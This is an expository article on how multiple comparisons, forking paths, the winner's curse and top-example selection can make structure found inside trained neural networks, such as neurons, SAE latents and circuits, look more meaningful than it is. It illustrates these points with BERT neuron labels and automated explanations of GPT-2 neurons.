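# Forking paths and multiple comparisons in the search for structure inside trained neural networks

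## What researchers look for inside a network, and how selection can mislead them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's internal parts to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behavior. Nobody knows in advance what computations those numbers will produce, so researchers look for structure after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them.

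Looking for structure inside a trained network involves selection at three steps. The network can be divided into parts in many ways, each division produces many parts to examine, and there are usually several reasonable measures of whether a part does what it seems to do. Researchers tend to make these choices after seeing the data, so some candidates will look meaningful by chance. Some methods also produce meaningful-looking candidates in any network, even one that has learned nothing. Psychologists, brain-imaging researchers and geneticists faced versions of this problem earlier, and the terms "multiple comparisons" and "forking paths" come from outside AI.

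### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. A neuron multiplies the activations that reach it by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce one activation of its own. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which combine blocks of neurons with attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another.

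A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, the direction with weights 0.5, −1 and 1 has the value 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 2 on that input. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Even a layer with only a thousand neurons has infinitely many directions that researchers could inspect.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that researchers think the network represents, usually with a neuron or a direction. Many authors also use the word for the direction itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers should speak of a feature only when the activation predicts the property and changing the activation changes the related behaviour. They also explain that attention moved from neurons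 to directions because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own activation on each input, and researchers usually label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

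Other claims concern groups of parts. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A partition divides all of a network's units into groups called modules. The number of candidate circuits and partitions grows quickly with the size of the network. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and any subset of them could in principle be a circuit.

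Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. In ablation, they disable the component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they replace some activations on one input with those from another and see how the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a group of learned units that seemed to stand for Texas and, on a prompt about Oakland, another that seemed to stand for California. When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California group in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". To test a circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside it and measure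 its faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and exploration

Suppose a researcher suspects that one neuron responds to polite requests. She records its activation on 200 polite requests and 200 blunt ones and finds a higher average on the polite ones. Some gap will nearly always appear, since any two batches of sentences differ. The null hypothesis is that politeness makes no difference to this neuron and the gap comes from which sentences happened to land in each batch. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one she saw, if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05.

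People often misread the p-value as the probability that a result is a fluke. Gelman (2014), in *I didn’t say that! Part 2*, admits that this error got into the second sentence of a magazine article he had co-written about p-values, after the editors reworked the text and the writers checked it too quickly. Correctly defined, a p-value also depends on data the researcher never saw, namely the other samples that could have turned up if there were no real effect.

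The 5 percent figure also applies to only one test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that twenty independent tests on data with no effects will produce one significant result on average. A researcher who screens a whole layer may run thousands of tests. This multiple-comparisons problem can produce significant results even when there is no real structure to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports nominally significant correlations between the sentiment of film reviews and the activations of a language model with random weights, although a standard correction should remove them.

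Statisticians deal with this partly by separating exploration from confirmation. Exploration means looking through data for anything interesting. Confirmation means testing a hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand, on data that had no part in suggesting it. Interpretability relies heavily on exploration because researchers new to a network often do not know what to ask. Neel Nanda, in *How I think about my research process*, advises researchers in the field to begin with many quick experiments, plot things in many ways and keep a running document of highlights. Hypotheses come later, and Nanda recommends testing them sceptically and against strong baselines. This is sensible advice for finding things, but the highlights document records what stood out, so testing a hypothesis on the data that produced those highlights will tend to confirm it.

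### One test can still be one of many

Plenty of researchers would accept all this and add that it does not concern them, because they ran one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, wrote for these people. They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for all the choices that go into it (which cases to exclude, which measure to use, which comparison to make), and distinguish four procedures:

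- a simple classical test, *T(y)*, with nothing to choose;
- a test with choices settled before the data came in, *T(y; φ)*;
- a single test with choices that depend on the data, *T(y; φ(y))*, so that different data would have led to a different test;
- fishing, which means running many tests, *T(y; φ₁)*, *T(y; φ₂)* and so on, and reporting the best.

A p-value has its intended meaning only if researchers settled their analysis choices in advance. Researchers tend to hear the term "multiple comparisons" as an accusation of fishing, and they reply, truthfully, that they did only one analysis. That answers the accusation, but it does not show that they made their choices beforehand.

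Suppose politeness has no effect on the neuron, and the researcher has two independent and equally noisy batches of text, one of emails and one of forum posts. She looks at both, sees a larger gap in the emails, thinks of a good reason to study politeness there, and runs one test on the emails at the 0.05 level. The test is significant whenever the larger gap exceeds the significance threshold, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. Running both tests and reporting the better one would have given the same false positive rate. The rate rises because she chose the emails after seeing the gaps. If she had chosen them without looking at the gaps, because they were easier to label, it would have stayed at 5 percent.

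In real studies the forks are harder to see, because each choice follows naturally from the theory. Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 psychology paper which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers insisted that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. Yet the researchers combined red and pink, when a result for either colour alone would also have fitted the theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while a similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and the hypothesis that a network represents politeness can be tested in at least as many ways as the one about clothing colour.

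In a letter that appears in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Michael Wiebe, an economics student, asked Gelman whether forking paths are just multiple testing by another name. The statistical problem is the same, but it arises even if nobody runs the other tests. A researcher can therefore look through her own records, find a single analysis and wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect her. Gelman and Loken also answer the objection that it is unfair to criticise people for what they would have done with other data. They argue that anyone who uses a p-value has already agreed to reason about other data, because a p-value is defined in terms of data that could have been observed.

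They are rightly more sympathetic to a researcher who says that different data would have produced a different paper, because a paper should report what the researcher found. They would call such a paper exploratory and stop relying on its p-values.

Researchers may fish for results a little more often than Gelman and Loken assume, who say they have no reason to think it happens regularly. In *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed the researchers behind nine published studies, mostly in human-computer interaction, about the analyses they had tried. Of the reasons given for running alternative analyses, 45 percent were to look for a more desirable result, 30 percent were that the planned analysis had failed, and 16 percent were to check a conclusion already reached. Interviews with nine volunteers cannot establish how common these practices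 are, and none of the nine worked on interpretability. Still, the interviews suggest that deliberate searching and innocent forking occur side by side, often within one project.

Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real effects, large samples and little measurement error. Interpretability researchers can often get large samples. The shirt study had 100 internet volunteers and 24 students, whereas someone studying a language model can often generate another ten thousand sentences in a morning. This makes pure sampling luck easier to rule out, but researchers still have to choose what kind of sentence to generate. Larger samples also don't help with the cases that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards as harder, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect the same method finds in a randomised network.

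### An imagined project

Suppose a researcher carries out a project to find out whether a twelve-layer language model represents that a request is polite. She is honest and careful, and she will run only one significance test.

She records activations in all twelve layers and finds that layer 7 best separates polite requests from blunt ones. This seems natural, since one might expect abstract properties of a sentence to show up in the middle of a network. But if the best layer had been layer 2, she could have said that politeness is mostly a matter of words like "please", and if it had been layer 11, that the model uses politeness to set the tone of its reply. No single neuron in layer 7 stands out, so she fits a direction. If one had stood out, her paper would have been about that neuron. It would not help her to say that she followed a rule, "use the layer with the best separation". *The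 garden of forking paths* (Rubin, 2017), a summary with the same title as Gelman and Loken's paper, describes a parallel case in which a psychologist drops a questionnaire item whenever it lowers the questionnaire's consistency in the current sample. That rule is definite, but it still leads to different analyses in different samples.

She next decides which data to keep. The direction works well on customer emails and poorly on forum posts. She rereads the posts, finds that many are sarcastic, and drops them because their labels are unreliable. The labels may well be unreliable, but she had no reason to reread the emails, where the result was good, so any bad labels there stay in the dataset. Gelman and Loken found the same pattern in a study of arm circumference and political attitudes, where an effect in the American sample became significant once the researchers had removed two questionnaire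 items as unreliable.

She has three candidate metrics: the gap in average activation, the accuracy with which the direction sorts polite from blunt, and the change in the model's replies when she ablates the direction. The sorting accuracy looks impressive and the ablation effect is weak, so she decides that ablation is a crude measure and reports the accuracy. Gelman and Loken discuss this reasoning too. They accept that the measure with the significant result may really be the least noisy one, but say it is still a mistake to draw the conclusion from that measure alone. If ablation had given the strong result, she would have preferred it and argued, with good reason, that causal evidence is better than correlation.

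She also has to choose a threshold above which the direction counts as active, a decision that looks minor. At 1.0 the direction is active on a fair number of blunt requests, and at 2.0 on almost none, so she uses 2.0. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in this field may lack theoretical grounding, in which case researchers have to choose them from the data.

Finally, she needs examples for the paper, and she shows the eight sentences that make her point most clearly. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples among the field's standing problems. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in the paper are successes, which they call "a biased sample". They did remove one forking path by choosing labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions,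 so those effects could not influence the labels.

The researcher could choose among twelve layers, a neuron or a direction, three versions of the dataset, three metrics and three thresholds, which makes 648 possible analyses without counting the choice of examples. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes the same multiplication in a neighbouring field, where the choices include prompt, model and metric. Many of the 648 analyses would agree with one another, and nearly all of them might if the model represents politeness strongly. She could find out by running them, as Mahale did with seven kinds of choice in a single circuit analysis, where the conclusion often changed.

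Our researcher runs one analysis, on layer 7, with emails, sorting accuracy and a cutoff of 2.0, and gets p = 0.01. She reports every setting accurately. To correct the p-value, a reader would also need to know which analysis she would have chosen for each of the other datasets she might have drawn. Her paper reports only her choice for the dataset she drew, and she probably could not say what she would have chosen for the others.

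## What chance alone produces in a large search

The politeness researcher could have analysed her data in 648 ways. She could have examined far more candidates than that, and we can estimate how good the best of them would look if none of them meant anything.

### Counting the candidates

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and they used 32 latents per dimension, a standard ratio, for a total of 73,728. The same ratio gave 131,072 latents for one layer of Llama-3-8B.

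There are many more possible circuits. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, using one standard way of drawing the model as a graph. The model has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and a layer of neurons. Every head has three inputs, and each input can receive a connection from the model's input and from every component in earlier blocks. Each connection can be in or out of a circuit, so there are 2 to the power 32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. About 3.6 × 10³⁸ of these have exactly ten connections, a common size in Mahale's results. There are 4,213,597 ways to partition 12 attention heads into modules, and 27,644,437 ways to partition 13.

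These totals somewhat exaggerate the size of the search, because many candidates are nearly the same. Two circuits that differ by one connection, for example, will usually have almost the same faithfulness. But researchers can still examine only a tiny fraction of the candidates by hand, so they need a procedure that scores candidates and picks the best.

### Noise latents and random labels

Suppose that all 73,728 latents are noise, and that each one's activation on each sentence is an independent draw from a roughly normal distribution. The researcher takes 300 sentences and labels each one "polite" or "blunt" by tossing a coin. She then calculates the correlation *r* between each latent and the labels, though every true correlation is zero.

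With *n* sentences, the sample correlation of a noise latent is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*, which is 0.058 for 300 sentences. It is significant at the 0.05 level when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, or beyond about ±0.113. One noise latent in twenty passes this threshold by chance, so 73,728 of them would produce about 73,728 × 0.05 ≈ 3,700 significant correlations. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a researcher finds hundreds of latents out of 32,000 that seem to go with sentiment. At the 0.05 level, 32,000 independent noise latents would produce about 1,600, so finding hundreds would not be evidence that any of them track sentiment.

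The best latent takes a little more work. Let *p* now stand for the number of latents, and measure each correlation in standard deviations. The probability that a normal variable lies more than *t* standard deviations from zero falls roughly in proportion to e^(−*t*²/2)/*t*. The largest of *p* values should lie near the point where the expected number beyond it drops to about one. Ignoring the division by *t*, this means *p* × e^(−*t*²/2) ≈ 1, or *t*² ≈ 2 ln *p*. Putting the division back subtracts ln ln *p*, and the remaining constants almost cancel when one takes the average. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, prove a version of this result for correlations:

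*n* × (largest *r*)² ≈ 2 ln *p* − ln ln *p*

For 73,728 latents, ln *p* is 11.21 and ln ln *p* is 2.42, so the right-hand side is 22.42 − 2.42 = 20.0. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 0.258. If she repeated the exercise with new noise, the best correlation would be between about 0.24 and 0.28 nine times out of ten. In a test of a single latent, a correlation of 0.26 on 300 sentences has a p-value of around 0.000006, which would convince most people who saw only that latent.

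The largest correlation produced by chance grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Ten times as many latents would raise it only to 0.29. It shrinks much faster with more data, and 30,000 sentences would bring it down to 0.026. About 3,700 latents would still pass the 0.05 level, regardless of the number of sentences.

Combining latents raises the correlations that chance can produce even further. By the theory of Fan and colleagues, the best combination of ten noise latents would correlate with her coin tosses at roughly 0.7. They also used real data from 90 people to try to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, and the fitted values correlated with the real ones at 0.92. This was no better than they would expect from the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements. Only sets of two or three measurements had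 a higher correlation than expected by chance.

### Correlated latents and sparse latents

Real latents are correlated. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, since each latent still has a 5 percent chance of being one, but the actual number varies much more from one set of labels to the next. If all 73,728 latents were copies of one another, she would find no significant latents 95 percent of the time and 73,728 the other 5 percent.

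Correlation between latents also lowers the best chance result, though the effect can be small. If the latents came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be about 7,400 distinct ones, and the best chance result would still be about 0.23. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, half of them correlated with each other at 0.8, and found only a modest effect on the largest chance correlation. When the dependence is strong, they recommend simulating the benchmark with variables that have the same correlations as the candidates.

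Sparsity can change the answer more. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had between 80 and 320 latents active at a time, so the average latent was inactive more than 99.5 percent of the time. If the researcher records one position in each sentence, the average latent will be active on about one of her 300 sentences. Many latents will be active on none of them and will drop out of the search.

When labels are evenly split, latents that are active on only a few sentences usually can't reach high correlations. A latent that is equally active on ten sentences, all of them polite, has a correlation of only 0.19. But about one in 600 noise latents with ten active sentences will have the same label on all ten by chance. Researchers who interpret such a latent from its top examples would see a perfect pattern, even though its correlation is unremarkable.

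Rare properties cause the opposite problem. Suppose only three of the 300 sentences have the property. A noise latent active on a single sentence has a 1 percent chance of landing on one of those three, which would give it a correlation of 0.58 with the property. Ten thousand such latents would produce about a hundred correlations of that size. Fan and colleagues warn that the theory of the largest correlation is sensitive to heavy-tailed data, which has occasional extreme values. A latent that is nearly always zero is an example. The figure of 0.26 is therefore a guide only for dense, roughly normal activations.

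### The winner's curse

On 300 new sentences, the researcher's best noise latent would have an average correlation of zero. Real effects also shrink on new data, because a measured effect is the true effect plus luck, and candidates with good luck are more likely to have the largest measurement. In genetics, where researchers routinely test a million variants, this is called the winner's curse. *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability* defines it as the systematic overestimation of effects that researchers select with a threshold. Picking the top of a ranking also leads to overestimation. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* calls the bias from a threshold selection bias and the bias from a ranking ranking bias.

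*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) contains a formula for the size of the error when someone measures *K* candidates and keeps the best. If the comparison itself adds no bias, the winner's measured effect exceeds its true effect on average by

(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured effects, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal variables. For *K* = 73,728 candidates, κ is about 4.3.

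Suppose the latents have real correlations with politeness, mostly tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Measuring them on 300 sentences adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.058, so the measured correlations have a standard deviation of 0.065, and only 21 percent of their variance comes from differences in the true correlations. The latent with the highest measured correlation will show about 0.28, but its true correlation will average about 0.06. A colleague who tests that latent on another 300 sentences will usually get a non-significant result and may conclude that the effect was never there. With 30,000 sentences, the same search would overstate the top latent's correlation by less than 0.005.

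*The projack*, a paper on correcting this bias, describes a study of psoriasis that tested 480,000 genetic markers in 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls. A follow-up study re-measured ten of the top markers in 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, and all ten associations were weaker than in the original study. The association that was originally strongest shrank comparatively little. This fits the account of online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), in which the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold and falls as the true effect grows, since a large effect can pass the threshold without luck.

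The winner's curse can also affect someone who tests a single candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by an amount *e*, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of *e*, and the developer accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the measurement is unbiased overall, but among accepted changes it is too optimistic by about 1.53*e* on average. An accepted change therefore appears, on average, to improve the system by about half *e* when it actually makes it worse by *e*. Writing up a latent only when it looks good introduces the same kind of bias.

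### Searching without a list

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a list of candidates. Researchers looking for a direction often have no list because they use gradient search. They start with arbitrary weights, measure how well the direction separates polite from blunt sentences, calculate which small change to the weights would improve the score fastest, make that change and repeat. At the end they have one direction and can run one test on it.

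But the data determined every step. In Gelman and Loken's notation this is *T(y; φ(y))*, where *φ* includes 2,304 weights, and different labels would have led to a different direction. Gradient search quickly approaches the best direction without trying the others. Fan and colleagues define their largest chance correlation over all linear combinations of the chosen number of variables, and they note that the benchmark does not depend on how a researcher found the fit, so it is the same for gradient search as it would be for trying every combination.

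The number of weights now matters more than the number of tests. With 2,304 weights and 300 sentences, some direction will almost always reproduce any set of labels exactly, even random ones. Even with 23,041 sentences, the best direction would explain about 2,304/23,040, or 10 percent, of the variance in random labels, a correlation of about 0.32. The best single neuron out of 2,304 would reach a correlation of only about 0.024 with the same labels. A researcher who thinks she has tested one direction, and compares her result with what one fixed direction would achieve by chance, will badly underestimate how strong a correlation chance can produce.

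She also can't fix this by counting her tests, because the search has no separate tests to count. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) extends the chance benchmark from correlations to more general fitted models. The benchmark is how good a fit the selection could achieve if the outcome were unrelated to the data. A complicated gradient search may have no convenient formula for this, but she can estimate it by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole search.

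### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Luck is only one reason why an explanation can be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues separate four failures that people often group together as fragility:

- Estimation error is variation in the result from one dataset, random seed or group of settings to another. Méloux and colleagues put missing corrections for multiple comparisons here.
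- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. A researcher who insists on a single direction will run into this if the network represents politeness in a more complicated way.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit all the chosen evidence equally well, which can happen when two circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour.
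- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for instance, a researcher shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

Multiple comparisons belong under estimation error because unlimited data would remove the problem. If the researcher had unlimited sentences, the measured correlation of every noise latent would go to zero, and the winner's curse would disappear. (Results would still vary between random seeds, so she would still need to repeat the analysis with several.) Other problems would remain. If no single direction represents politeness, more sentences would only show more precisely how badly the best one fits. Two circuits that fit equally well would still do so. She would know the exact correlation between a latent and politeness, but not whether the model uses that latent. A correction for multiple comparisons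 can't fix these problems, because it only separates results that luck could explain from results that it couldn't, which unlimited data would already do.

A large search does make one of these other failures more likely. Méloux and colleagues argue that when the evidence does not single out one explanation, the probability of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the size and complexity of the set of candidates. A stricter significance threshold doesn't help choose between explanations that all fit.

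Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a simple example in which two coordinates always have the same value but the output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly correlated with the output in any amount of data, yet changing it does not affect the output. They also prove, more generally, that data from ordinary prompts determine the output's response only along directions in which activations naturally vary. If an intervention pushes the activations in some other direction, the same data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless one makes further assumptions about the network.

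They then measured the gap in four language models, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected latents by their statistical association with the model's answer, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. For each selected latent, they used a regression to predict how much pushing the activations in that latent's direction would change the output, and compared the prediction with the effect calculated from the model's gradients. The median effect was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the prediction, depending on the model. When disabling a single latent changed the output, the regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17 to 35 percent of cases, counting a prediction of zero as wrong. The gradients predicted it correctly in 91 to 97 percent.

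Guo and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt, which they chose afterwards. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Disabling the latent that ranked first by association barely changed that probability, while disabling the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Association was still useful for finding candidates. They also chose groups of latents by association and by gradient, then disabled each group on new prompts. The gradient groups had larger average effects in three of the four models, but the association groups did better in Gemma-2-2B.

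## Neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers often label neurons, like SAE latents, by reading the few texts that activate each one most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined how well such labels fit other texts. It was the first study to call a label's failure to fit other texts an "interpretability illusion", a term others later applied to misleading results from activation patching.

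### Neuron 221

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It produces 768 numbers at a special marker that opens each sentence, and people often use them as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each number a neuron, but most researchers use that word for a model's hidden units, and these numbers are BERT's final output. This difference matters for the 2026 results below.

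Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to questions of that form. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones all began with a date, and their subjects were Everton's stadium plans, a Battle of Britain pilot and a record contract for Queen. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

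To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. For each randomly chosen neuron and each random direction, they took the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. They also drew sets of ten random sentences for comparison. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern covering at least three of the ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

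| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

The most important comparison is with random directions, which produced patterns just as often as neurons did. Their patterns also covered as many sentences, 6.9 out of ten against 6.8 for neurons. Yet nothing about training gives a reason to expect a concept at a direction drawn at random. If the study had compared neurons only with random sentences, the difference of 80 percent against 14 percent would have looked like strong evidence that BERT's neurons have meanings. The samples show no sign of an advantage for neurons, but they are too small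 to rule out a modest one.

The two controls correspond to different null hypotheses. Random sentences show how often people see patterns in unselected text, while random directions show how often they see patterns in sentences selected by something other than a neuron. A claim about what a particular neuron means requires that people see patterns more often for that neuron than for random directions, and using more sentences or annotators would not have helped meet that requirement.

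### Where the patterns come from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 numbers with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions of the space. The top sentences from different corpora therefore come from different regions and need not resemble one another.

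That explains why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, they point to local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. The far end of almost any direction may contain a small cluster of similar sentences, and a reader who sees ten of them will notice what they share, even if that property does not generally become more common along the direction. To test this, they compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions annotators had found meaningful (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). Both overlaps are tiny on a scale that runs to 1, and in two of the four corpora the difference was not significant at 0.05, so local coherence may be only part of the explanation.

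The remaining cause is the six annotators, who individually found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. The table also implies that a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Many interpretability papers rely on one researcher reading examples, without a blind comparison.

Labels for different neurons can also rest on the same few unusual sentences. One Quora question about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 1 percent, and even when they removed 10 percent.

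They did find some directions with a consistent meaning, using a method that did not depend on top sentences. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and counted 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) in each group. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs showed a frequency that rose or fell steadily through all five groups. Random ordering of the groups would produce such a trend 1.7 percent of the time. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. This is far more than expected by chance, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one corpus held in the other three. The tokens with the most consistent trends included "can", "is" and "are", which are far less specific than a theme such as song titles.

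### Reading only the strongest activations

Ten sentences out of 164,246 is about 0.006 percent of the corpus. Choosing the ten with the highest activations selects for extremes, as does choosing the latent with the highest correlation. Suppose a neuron's activation rises slightly when a sentence is polite, long or a question. The highest activations will tend to come from sentences with all three properties, so a reader will see long, polite questions and label the neuron accordingly. Most of the sentences that activate it moderately will not be long, polite questions.

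Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect the top examples account for. They disabled neurons one at a time in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded how the accuracy and loss (how far off the model's predictions are) changed on each test image. The 100 images that most activated a neuron, 0.2 percent of the total, accounted for 1.5 percent of its effect on average. The top half accounted for 77 percent. These figures add up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, so many small changes can outweigh a few large ones. Still, top examples can miss part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in the study responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

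Top examples can only show what the strongest activations have in common. If a researcher samples images from all activation levels instead, she can test whether the label predicts the activation of an image she hasn't seen. "Skiing" would predict well at the top of that neuron's range and fail lower down. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fit the weights on 70 percent of the images, and test the predictions on a separate 20 percent. Older explanations did poorly on this test, and theirs scored more than three times as high on one of its two measures.

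However, the new data have to come from a different source, because held-out data from the same collection would not have exposed the BERT illusion. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split the Quora questions into two halves, neuron 221 would probably have looked like a song-title neuron in both.

Even several corpora may not contain a neuron's strongest inputs. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) used gradient search to construct inputs for 924 BERT neurons. The best real word reached only about 3 percent of the activation that the constructed input produced. The constructed inputs resembled no actual word, so they may reveal little about how BERT handles ordinary text, but they do show that a neuron's "top-activating" inputs are only the strongest among those tested.

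### Re-testing automated explanations

Nobody can read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have language models do it. In 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, proposed an explanation, and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers have since adapted this procedure to SAE latents.

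Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. They generated words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and the neurons fired on 64 percent of them. They also searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neurons fired, and the explanations covered 50 percent of these. A neuron explained as "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

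The original score missed these errors because the team calculated it from five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose explanation is "2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, that happens about 0.5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

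The explanations did contain real information. They averaged 0.56 on a combined measure of both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, while explanations assigned to random neurons scored 0.00. But this advantage nearly disappeared when Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on several neurons at once. Sixteen neurons with closely matching explanations scored 0.73, and sixteen random neurons from the layer scored 0.69. A random control in BERT also did almost as well as the units with the right labels.

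They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they used activation patching to replace one neuron's activation with its value for a different year, then checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts the explanations assigned to them. If many neurons carry the year together, changing one may have little effect on the answer, so this result is stronger evidence against the claim that individual neurons control the answer than against the labels themselves.

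*NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's different activation patterns before explaining them, and its explanations predict activations better than single-pass explanations in three open models. But the scores given to explanations can also be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), human reviewers checked 100 explanations that an automated judge had scored zero. They traced 43.5 percent of the failures to poor reference labels, which another language model had written from example activations, and 11 percent to the judge. Only 27 percent were plain errors by the model that wrote the explanations.

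### The 2026 case for single neurons

By 2023 many researchers had turned away from neurons, and Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. The OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs.

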